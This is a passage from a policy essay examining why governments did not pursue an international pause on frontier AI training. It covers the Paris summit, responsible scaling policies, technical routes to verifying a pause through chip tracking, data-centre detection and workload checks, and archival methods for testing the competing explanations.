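Bouverot had a different reason for leaving out catastrophic risks. Transformer reported that she had dismissed them as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Someone who believes this can set a pause aside without worrying about China or growth, because they see nothing for it to prevent. None of the five rival explanations quite covers such disbelief, though it strengthens the growth explanation, because investment is an easy choice for an official who sees no danger.

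### Missed opportunity or welcome correction

Many people who worry about extreme risks thought governments had wasted the summit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, the group that later helped bring a moratorium before the House of Lords, told Transformer that the declaration was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British safety institute, thought it contained only platitudes.

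Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, welcomed a "shift away" from talk of existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability, inclusion and the future of work. They noted that large companies often call for safety rules that would protect them from new competitors, a suspicion Vance had also expressed. An article on eTrade for all likewise called the summit a success that had brought "much-needed clarity".

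This second reading, that the other harms had finally received their due, is less convincing because the summit did little about them. Governments promised a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and welcomed another observatory on energy. Claire Fernandez of the digital rights group EDRi told Hersey that the summit had "completely ignored" AI's harms to people and the environment. Tasioulas and colleagues were also critical, calling the summit a missed opportunity because democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI.

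The disagreement affects how to judge governments for neglecting a pause, but not whether they neglected it. An official who thought discrimination or job losses were more urgent than catastrophe had a reason to spend less time on severe risks, but holding that view did not amount to examining a pause.

### Scaling policies after Paris

Responsible scaling policies also depended on governments' interest in severe risks, so the Paris summit should have weakened the scaling-policy framing too by pushing those risks aside, and it appears to have done so. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies that made the Seoul commitments had agreed to help define their thresholds before the Paris summit. CSIS found that many of them had kept their promises, but at the summit they showed off new products and none presented its safety framework.

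interface's *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) records that the commitments were still discussed on the first morning, when a panel of company representatives, researchers and a Japanese vice-minister considered what they had achieved. Hersey's *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (2025) reports that speakers at the summit described the results as patchy and thought legislation might be necessary. But the promise to monitor companies' progress had already been dropped from the declaration.

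This counts against the strongest version of the displacement claim. If scaling policies had been the main thing keeping a pause off the agenda, a pause should have had a better chance once governments lost interest in those policies, but governments lost interest in both. Other causes were apparently enough to keep a pause off the agenda after February 2025, whatever effect scaling policies had before then.

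The Paris summit is an imperfect test because it also reduced attention to the danger itself, and a pause depends on that attention even more than a scaling policy does. A fairer test would be a government that stayed worried about catastrophe but ignored the companies' frameworks. Britain stayed worried but did not ignore the frameworks, since its institute continued to work closely with the developers.

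Governments also kept only part of the scaling-policy framing. In New Delhi they recognised voluntary measures by industry but did not mention thresholds or what a company should do if its safeguards fell short. An official who knew scaling policies only from that declaration would learn that companies were looking after safety, but not that some had once promised to stop if their safeguards were inadequate.

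## Doubt that a pause could be verified

According to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's April 2023 hearing, Jason Matheny of RAND said it would be "very difficult to broker an international agreement" to pause AI in a verifiable way, and added, "I think that would be close to impossible." He gave no reason, and Senator Rounds did not ask for one.

Verification is the means by which the parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. Doubt about it supports a short argument against a pause:

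1. A pause is useful only if other states pause too.
2. States will pause only if they can check that the others have.
3. They cannot check.
4. So a pause is not worth pursuing.

The first premise does not hold for a short pause by a country that is ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. During that time it would need to check only its own companies, which it could inspect under its own laws.

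States also sign some promises that nobody can check. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how their November 2026 agreement on human control of military AI would work. Such a promise is easy to make if neither government was planning to hand military decisions to AI, but a long mutual pause would require both to give up something they want. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that states often refuse to bind themselves unless they can see that the others are bound. For a long pause, then, the argument depends mainly on whether compliance can be checked.

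### What a verifier would look for

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A verifier can therefore look for the chips instead of the software, which is easy to copy and hide.

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. In one day the chip performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

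A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP (total operations) then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 320 chips for 90 days.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre would have to be for outsiders not to notice it. They estimated that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts (MW) of power. The table combines their analysis with the arithmetic above.

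| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Could outsiders spot the site if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | Yes, by satellite |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | Yes, by satellite |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | Probably not, because the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | No, because the chips would fit in a few shipping containers |

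Someone evading a pause could use fewer chips for longer. A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would need 289 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. In six months, the length of the pause that campaigners requested in 2023, it could complete only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A short pause is therefore easier to verify than a long one, because a hidden site has less time to train a model.

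### Counting and finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. If a factory refused to co-operate, the parties could try to halt its production.

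Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. But they would draw about a gigawatt of power, and keeping every site below 10,000 chips would require at least 100 sites.

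Verifiers can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, so they also need to find data centres. The best clue visible from above is the cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

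Electricity records are another clue, since data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate day and night. However, so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States alone. A verifier would also need the local power company's help, which a cheating government could forbid.

Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ run in about a month.

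### Checking what the chips are doing

Most proposals would let companies keep running their existing models, which makes monitoring harder, as a commenter pointed out on *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post about Koopmanschap and Barten's paper. Inspectors would have to tell permitted work from secret training. If a pause covered all use of AI chips, they would only have to confirm that the power was off.

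The simplest method is to ask the operator to declare what each chip is doing and then measure something the operator cannot easily fake. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes two earlier studies of this kind. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current a chip drew and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models their program had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, using readings from the chips themselves. In both methods, the verifier trains the detection program on examples of cheating, so an operator may get past it with a disguise nobody anticipated.

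Even without disguises, a test that wrongly flagged 3% of honest chips would produce 300 false alarms at a site with 10,000 chips, about as many as the 320 chips that a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need. Repeated tests would help if the errors were random, because the chips used for secret training would keep failing the test for weeks.

A more thorough method lets the verifier check the computation without learning the operator's secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a version that works roughly as follows:

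1. As each computation runs, the operator's equipment produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
2. The operator later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. That centre confirms that the data match the commitment and tests whether the computation obeyed the rules, for instance by running part of it again.
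4. The verifier receives the result of the test but never sees the data.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices that record the traffic between chips. Harack and colleagues think developers could build and install some types of these devices within months, because they don't have to be as advanced as the chips they monitor. However, the scheme fails if an operator can run a computation that leaves no commitment, so inspectors would have to examine the hardware first and then watch it continuously.

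People can catch some of what these technical checks miss. Inspectors can live near registered sites, install tamper-proof cameras and demand access to suspicious buildings at short notice. Governments can interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if a group of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town. Harack and colleagues think such checks could be set up quickly but are too unreliable to depend on alone. A small secret site would also employ few people who might report it.

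Verification can rely on several imperfect checks. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret site, the chance that all three would miss it would be 12.5% (0.5³). In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because a government that hides a building from satellites will probably falsify its electricity records too.

### What the three reports concluded

Harack and colleagues, whose report appeared in July 2025, had three main findings:

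1. States could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. For some they could use existing hardware. For rules about what data centres compute, including AI training, they would need a few years of serious effort.
2. Some agreements face technical and political barriers that may be too great, above all detailed rules for AI weapons.
3. Research and policy changes now would make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a threat to states' secrets.

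They made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Developers could split the training of a large model among distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites would matter as well as large ones. Algorithms might improve quickly. Armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. The last two assumptions create the main political difficulty, because the information that proves compliance may also help an enemy.

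In a summary table, they rated rules for data centre computations as unverifiable if states introduced them immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This supports Matheny's judgement for 2023 but undermines it as a permanent reason to ignore a pause.

Four months later, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to approve and monitor any others above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone cheating would need many such clusters working together.

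Scher and colleagues proposed a low training limit because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model would need. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal under it. But a low limit is harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposed training limits, of which one is 10²⁴ FLOP, one is 10²⁵ and two are 10²⁷. A single site big enough to break the 10²⁷ limit in 90 days would be easy to find, while one that broke the 10²⁴ limit could be in any office building.

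Scher and colleagues nevertheless judged that their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, while Harack and colleagues thought data centre rules were not yet verifiable. The two groups probably disagree because they would accept different amounts of intrusion. Scher and colleagues would move the chips into monitored sites and give foreign inspectors continuous access. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the chips' owners would have to switch them off. Harack and colleagues wanted methods that armies and companies could accept without exposing their secrets. Whether a pause can be verified today therefore depends partly on how much secrecy and computing power governments would give up for it.

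Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divided verification into three parts: preventing registered chips from being used to break the rules, registering all new chips, and finding hidden chips. They expect that existing proposals could handle the first two, even if a treaty had to prohibit much smaller training runs. Finding hidden chips becomes infeasible as sites shrink, and the difficulty rises sharply below 10,000 chips per site.

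These reports are not independent of one another. Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, and Koopmanschap and Barten borrowed their three-part division from his treaty. Two of the three groups also want an international agreement to restrict AI, but their conclusion about hidden sites is more credible because it works against their cause.

### Better algorithms shrink the target

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start of a pause could be matched later with far fewer chips.

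| Years later | Training compute for the same capability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 130 |

After about 13 months, the run would need fewer than 10,000 chips and satellites might miss it. After a little more than four years, it would fall below Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and become legal, unless the parties had lowered the limit. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

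The table may exaggerate the problem, because researchers usually test new algorithms on large numbers of chips and a pause would restrict their experiments. But a pause that limited only the largest training runs would still allow many smaller ones, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient. That ban would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because people can develop new ideas without large, visible facilities. To enforce it, they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and on checks that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

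### Not yet verifiable and never verifiable

When Matheny called a verifiable pause "close to impossible", he may have meant that nobody had the tools yet or that no tools would ever be good enough. A government that merely lacks the tools should fund their development and reconsider a pause once they work. It has a good reason to drop the idea only if it thinks adequate tools can never exist.

The evidence suggests that a pause on large training runs cannot yet be verified but could be eventually, because the chips are countable, the buildings are visible and prototypes of the remaining tools exist. A pause on small hidden runs may well never be verifiable, and improving algorithms will gradually allow dangerous training to be done in such runs.

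Waiting therefore makes a pause harder to verify. If governments had begun five years of serious work when Matheny spoke, they would now be in the fourth year. If they begin in 2027 and finish in 2031, the work may come too late for capabilities that need 32,000 chips today, since the table suggests that about 130 would be enough by then. Monitoring registered chips would still be useful, but the parties would have to rely much more on spies to find unregistered ones.

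Matheny's recommendations at the hearing fit the milder meaning better. The licences he wanted for new models would require the American government to monitor domestic training, and the export controls he praised work only if officials can track where chips go. Monitoring training and tracking chips are two of the main components of a system for verifying a pause. The missing component was China's consent to inspections, which is as much a diplomatic problem as a technical one.

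### Catching a cheat and stopping one

Matheny moved within a few sentences from whether a pause would be "verifiable" to whether it would be "enforceable". Verification means detecting that a state is cheating, and enforcement means making it stop. A treaty can succeed at either one and fail at the other. If China openly withdrew from a pause, for example, the United States would know without satellite monitoring but would still need a way to respond.

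Scher and colleagues propose responding to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions first, then disrupting the offender's project by other means if necessary. They concede that a state with many chips could move quickly after breaking the treaty, leaving the others little time to respond. Destroying the chips would give the others more time, perhaps a decade, but would also end the use of safe models. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse what should happen after a violation is discovered.

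The United States already has export controls as an enforcement tool, although they weaken as China learns to make its own chips. The threat of resuming training may be even more useful. If each side can restart within days and detects cheating early, neither can expect to gain a long lead by cheating. Good verification would then remove much of the need for other enforcement.

Matheny's other objection was that the United States might not use a pause well. Verification cannot resolve this, because a government could be certain that every large data centre in the world had stopped training and still waste the time.

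### Did the doubt influence governments?

Doubt about verification arose early enough that it could have led governments to neglect a pause. Matheny expressed it four weeks after the 2023 letter. It is unclear whether officials dropped the idea of a pause because of this doubt or used the doubt to defend a choice they had already made.

If governments sincerely doubted that a pause could be verified, they should have tried to find out whether they were right. During the Cold War, governments that wanted arms control paid for research on how to check it. According to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own secret sites around 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment on verifying nuclear tests. According to Harack and colleagues,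 new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons possible.

Nothing on that scale has happened with AI. In August 2026 tomsmilton estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, on technical research into verifying international AI agreements. He counted about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects. He runs a Sheffield company that develops verification tools and would like the British government to fund more of this work, so he has a reason to make the field look neglected. But even if he missed four-fifths of the spending, the total would be only £75 million.

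Britain has spent more than that on AI safety and security in general. In October 2026 it announced about £600 million of funding, mostly to defend against AI-related threats to health and security, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The list in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute to test models, do research and develop technical standards, which is eight times tomsmilton's upper estimate for verification worldwide. No listed item is for verifying international agreements, although the institute could spend some of its funding on that.

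Two other British programmes fund related research. The UK government announced the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from an international group of public and private backers, and it pays for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The state research agency ARIA offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million for work on secure co-ordination between AI agents, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Some of the resulting security tools might help treaty inspectors, but neither programme was designed to find out whether states could verify a pause.

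Neither the British nor the American government appears to have published a technical assessment of whether a pause could be verified. The closest official document is probably Gladstone AI's action plan for the State Department, which did not represent the department's views. Intelligence agencies may have written secret studies, but if so, ministers and senators had good reason to mention the conclusion, at least in general terms, when somebody proposed a moratorium.

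British ministers never argued that a pause could not be verified, even after a peer suggested that argument to them in January 2026. In Washington, Trump and House Speaker Johnson instead cited America's lead over China. Johnson also ruled out a transnational agency, which might have been able to run inspections. If officials had regretted that a pause could not be verified, they would have shown more interest in ways to verify it.

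The new dialogue between Washington and Beijing was an opportunity to begin work on verification. But Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents the two governments would report through their new channel or what each side would have to disclose. They had not yet defined a duty to notify each other, which is one of the simplest foundations for verification.

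Researchers outside government have gone further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, describes three approaches the two countries could combine: human oversight, mathematical proof, and monitoring built into infrastructure. The scholars wrote that some of the methods were immature and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries would require more testing and the involvement of public authorities.

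The lack of official research is fairly strong evidence that the real obstacle was not a belief that a pause could not yet be verified, because officials who believed that would have had an obvious reason to commission research. It is weaker evidence against a belief that verification was impossible, since few people pay for research they expect to fail. An official who had heard Matheny say "close to impossible", and had no time to question it, might sincerely have dropped the matter. The doubt would then have caused neglect in the strict sense, because nobody would have examined the pause or the objection to it.

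A few individuals did act as sincere doubters should. In 2024 RAND, under Matheny, published a study of control mechanisms built into chips, though the study's purpose was to improve export controls. Amodei told the World Economic Forum that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down with geopolitical rivals, and in July 2026 he signed the statement asking Washington to help develop the tools.

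Doubt about verification may also have made responsible scaling policies more appealing to governments. A government can accept a company's promise to test its own models without inspecting foreign data centres. This gave officials who thought a mutual pause could not be verified a practical reason to prefer company safeguards.

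## What official documents could show

Only internal government documents could show whether officials preferred company safeguards because they doubted that anyone could verify a pause. No published study appears to have used such documents to test whether scaling policies pushed a pause off governments' agendas. A researcher could start with the public record, which is fairly revealing for Britain, and then request the most important unpublished documents.

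### What each explanation predicts

The researcher should write down predictions such as these before opening the files.

| Explanation | Trace it should leave | Where to look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement by scaling policies | After September 2023, officials drop a pause from a draft because companies already have thresholds and safeguards | Drafts of Britain's October 2023 paper on safety processes; briefings for the Bletchley summit | Officials had settled on safeguards alone before they knew of scaling policies; governments that barely knew of the policies ignored a pause just as much |
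| US-China competition | Estimates of how far China would advance during a pause; interest in a mutual pause | White House security papers, intelligence assessments, briefs for talks with Beijing | Officials showed no interest in a mutual pause even when they thought it could preserve the American lead |
| Economic growth | Estimates of lost output or investment; objections even to a worldwide pause | Impact assessments, finance ministries' comments on drafts | Officials found that a short pause would cost little and still ignored it |
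| Industry lobbying | A company's argument reaches officials and then appears in their next draft | Company submissions, notes of meetings, dated drafts | Officials left out a pause before companies had contacted them about limits |
| The Paris summit | Work on risk thresholds continues until the organisers stop it | Steering committee minutes, working group papers | The work had lapsed before France set the agenda |
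| Doubt about verification | Officials ask for a technical assessment, or put off a pause until the tools exist | Scientific advice, intelligence papers, research budgets | Officials heard that verification was feasible and still ignored a pause |

The last column matters most, because many documents would fit several rows. For example, a note about keeping investors happy would fit both the growth and lobbying explanations. A draft that changed after a company emailed about it would favour lobbying.

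Some causes may also reinforce each other, as Collier notes of the nuclear taboo and the American military's lack of preparation for small-scale nuclear war. A government that never considers a pause will not pay for ways to verify one, and the lack of verification methods then becomes a reason not to consider it. The researcher therefore needs to know whether the failure to consider a pause or the lack of verification methods came first.

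### Reasons before and after September 2023

The easiest test is to compare the reasons British officials gave for not limiting AI development in the months before and after 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published the first scaling policy.

A House of Commons inquiry suits this comparison well. It ran from October 2022 to May 2024 (UK Parliament, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*), so MPs were questioning the government about the same subject in both periods. The committee issued an interim report on 31 August 2023, and the government replied on 16 November (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, 2023). Drafts of that reply from before and after 19 September would be especially useful.

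The neglect had already begun in Britain by April 2023, so the scaling-policy framing was not needed to start it.

Officials were also asking about safeguards before any developer had published a scaling policy. On 4 September, the UK government set the objectives for the Bletchley summit. They included identifying "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take" to make advanced AI safer, but not deciding whether development should continue.

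But the publication date is only a rough guide to when officials first encountered the idea. On 12 September Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Paul Christiano had joined the taskforce's advisory board. Christiano had helped to shape METR's proposal for scaling policies. In the transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Hogarth mentions neither scaling policies nor a pause. He came closest to discussing a halt to AI when he said that models a company keeps under its own control give governments something like an off switch. Christiano may still have discussed scaling policies with officials privately, so a researcher would do better to look for the date of first contact than to rely on the publication date of 19 September.

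A defender of the displacement claim can reply that the framing mattered later. In April 2023 ministers were still casting doubt on the signatures under the Future of Life Institute's letter, and officials who don't take a danger seriously don't need scaling policies to ignore a pause. By the autumn the government did take the danger seriously. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records that on 9 November Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs that ministers could not dismiss the "countless experts" who warned that humans might lose control of AI. A government that believes this should find a pause more relevant than before. If it still doesn't consider one, then on this argument something must be stopping it, and scaling policies, which had just become available, could be the cause.

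This reply is reasonable, and it narrows the search. The documents most likely to support displacement date from about September 2023, when concern was rising, to mid-2024, when French officials began planning a summit on other subjects.

### Reasons ministers gave that autumn

Donelan had several chances to explain her policy. She spoke to the Commons on 9 November and gave evidence to its science committee on 13 December, in Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She gave four main reasons for not introducing an AI bill:

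- The government did not yet understand the risks well enough.
- A law would take about a year, while the next models were due within six months.
- Hasty legislation might stifle innovation.
- The government had already secured voluntary action, including the publication of companies' safety policies and an agreement to test models before release.

The same concern about innovation appeared in the March impact assessment, so growth was a consideration in both periods. The companies' safety policies were new. Donelan cited them to counter what she called a tendency to presume that "legislation is the only answer", and added that the work "should not all be on Government".

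This resembles displacement, but company policies helped to delay legislation, not a pause. It gives some support to Holden Karnofsky's worry that governments might treat such policies as sufficient. Donelan did not treat them as sufficient, since she also said that every country would eventually have to legislate. In the UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials likewise welcomed voluntary measures "on an interim basis" while they learned more.

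Nobody asked Donelan about a pause on either occasion, so her silence is weaker evidence of neglect than the replies of April 2023, when parliamentarians had asked directly. The change in the questions may be more interesting. Labour's spokesman wanted binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and the committee's chairman wanted regulators to have a legal duty to follow the government's principles. If scaling policies changed what people thought worth proposing, the effect should appear in the questions put to ministers as well as in the answers. A researcher should count both, while allowing that MPs may simply have lost interest in a letter that was seven months old.

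The reasons had hardly changed by May 2024. Donelan (2024) did not mention a pause when she wrote to the Lords committee, but said that before legislating, the government would have to consider whether new measures would "unduly dampen innovation and competition".

### Where stopping appears, and where it disappears

In its paper of 27 October 2023 on safety processes, the UK Government divided responsible capability scaling into seven practices. One was to "prepare to pause training runs or reduce access to deployed models" if a developer reached a risk threshold without the agreed safeguards. Officials advised developers to warn customers that they might lose access, and to plan how to limit the disruption. The government also mentioned the possible pause in its press release that day.

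Another passage of the paper came closer to the 2023 letter. It suggested that before training a model, developers could send the authorities an assessment that justified "why and how the training run is sufficiently low-risk to execute". The developer would then have to make a case for starting, although officials did not propose giving anyone the power to refuse. They described the whole paper as a menu for companies, not as policy.

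The paper's structure fits poorly with the displacement claim. It covers nine processes. Many leading companies had already committed to six of them in July 2023, two months before the first scaling policy, and officials suggested two more. The remaining process was responsible capability scaling. Without it, the paper would still have been a list of safeguards, but it would have contained almost nothing about stopping. Scaling policies seem to be the reason the paper includes a conditional pause, and the published text shows no sign that they displaced anything stronger. An early draft that included an immediate pause would change that assessment.

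Five days later, an immediate pause did come up on the first day of the Bletchley summit. One of the eight groups that met that day, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the loss of control over AI. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the day's discussions, the group thought it might be suitable to take stronger action soon, which could include more restrictions on, "or potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development". The group said this would let people keep enjoying existing AI while researchers worked on safety, but that such measures would depend on compliance and on whether governments could keep "bad actors" from getting around them.

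So a pause could still be discussed at an official meeting six weeks after the first scaling policy appeared. Donelan chaired another group that day, on how developers should "scale capability responsibly", a title that implies they will scale. But its participants noted a continuing debate about how far developers should scale and whether scaling was inevitable. They also agreed that company policies were only a baseline and did not replace regulation.

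On 2 November the UK government published its summary of the whole summit, with eight "more ambitious policies" for later meetings to consider. They included a legal footing for voluntary commitments, proof that a model is safe before its release, and government tests early in training. A pause was not among them, and the summary gave no reason for leaving it out. UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a separate account of the second day's group discussions, covers international collaboration, elections and the benefits of AI.

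The displacement claim predicts this pattern, which is the best lead in the public record but has other possible explanations. The earlier summary reports eight conversations separately, while the later one condenses the whole summit, so an idea raised in only one conversation could easily have dropped out. The hosts also wanted a result that both Washington and Beijing could accept. And the only doubt on record about the pause concerned compliance, which favours the verification explanation. Notes by whoever chose the eight policies would be more useful than any other document from that autumn.

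Ministers also left out the conditional pause when they spoke about scaling policies. Donelan told the Commons that she thought of responsible capability scaling as "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers". In December she told the committee that she wanted every leading company to adopt it "as a minimum". She did not say on either occasion that it involved being ready to stop. A smoke alarm only warns people, so an MP who heard the comparison would not have learned that the government's own paper mentioned pausing training runs. Short spoken remarks always leave things out, but these fit the worry that officials would take up the reassuring parts of a scaling policy and forget the rest.

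### Who wrote each record, and for whom

The public record contains reasons that ministers were willing to give. To find other reasons, a researcher needs several kinds of document and has to consider what each writer might have wanted to hide.

| Record | Who writes it, and for whom | Why the writer might hide a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts | Officials, for colleagues and other departments | They may settle awkward changes by telephone, so a draft shows what changed but not why |
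| Option lists | Officials, for ministers and often the public | They may leave out anything they expect the minister to dislike, to avoid looking naive |
| Submissions to ministers | Officials, for one minister | They may choose arguments that suit the minister, or write cautiously in case of a leak |
| Meeting records | Private secretaries and officials, for the file | They may use a vague phrase such as "to discuss AI" to protect a confidence |
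| Lobbying disclosures | Companies, for regulators and the public | They need only name a broad subject, and have no wish to publicise an unpopular request |
| Public speeches | Ministers and their staff, for voters, investors and other governments | They prefer respectable reasons to embarrassing ones |

Drafts and submissions are usually the most valuable documents because officials write them to get a decision rather than to win public approval. If an official told a minister that a pause would annoy the companies whose help Britain needed, that advice would reveal far more than a speech about innovation.

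British ministers did need that help. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the government's efforts depended on collaboration with AI companies, which had given it privileged access to their models. A government that depends on companies in this way has a reason not to raise a pause in public, whatever its officials think in private, and a reason not to admit why. The same dependence would make company safeguards attractive, so a private note about it could be evidence for the lobbying explanation, the displacement explanation or both.

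Some official statements are almost worthless as evidence because a minister would make them whether or not they were true. The Lords committee worried that the government relied too heavily on outside experts. Donelan replied that the government had brought expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality", and that the AI Safety Institute, which had recruited from leading AI companies, would not determine regulation. She may have been right, but a minister whose department was under the companies' influence would have written the same thing.

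The emphasis of an official document also depends on its intended reader. In January 2025 the new Labour government described its AI policy twice within a few days. The prime minister's foreword to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that the government, in its answer to the Commons committee, promised to consult on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Someone would overestimate how far growth had replaced safety if they read only the foreword, and underestimate it if they read only the answer.

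### Shared wording and copied text

British officials plainly borrowed from the developers. "Responsible capability scaling" is nearly the same phrase as "responsible scaling", and the thresholds, safeguards and conditional pause all match. The resemblance shows that the two groups had contact, and they had many opportunities for it. Hogarth's taskforce began with a single machine-learning researcher and relied on recruiting more from universities and companies. The UK Government wrote that it had worked with companies, academics and civil society throughout the time it was drafting its October paper. Christiano also reviewed the discussion paper on AI risks that the UK Government (2023) published two days earlier.

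Showing that the phrase affected the fate of a pause takes more evidence than showing that officials borrowed it. Officials who had already decided to rely on safeguards might have borrowed it because it described their existing plan. The researcher therefore has to compare what officials were considering before and after the contact. If a draft from August 2023 discussed a general halt and the October version had only responsible capability scaling, the borrowing probably affected the outcome. If the August draft contained only safeguards, officials had used the phrase to rename the approach they already had.

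Companies that used the phrase in their answers to the UK Government may have copied it from the government's request for their policies. Its place at the top of the list proves little, because officials wrote that the processes were not in order of importance. Companies' support for a policy is equally ambiguous. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its reply to a public consultation, the UK Government noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported its approach. The companies may have shaped the approach, or they may have been relieved by a policy ministers had chosen for other reasons.

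Copying also makes evidence look more plentiful than it is. The British summary of the Bletchley summit contains a sentence about AI's growing capabilities and their "profound economic and societal consequences". UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement to the Commons a week later, repeats it, and UK Parliament published the same statement for the Lords. A search for the phrase would find three official documents, but they should count as one piece of evidence because they have one origin.

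Omissions also spread by copying. If an official leaves a pause out of a briefing and five departments paste from it, none of their papers will mention a pause, although only one person made the choice. Before counting documents, the researcher should group those that share whole sentences and look for the earliest version in each group. A later paper counts as separate evidence only if its author added something, such as a new reason.

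### Getting access to the papers

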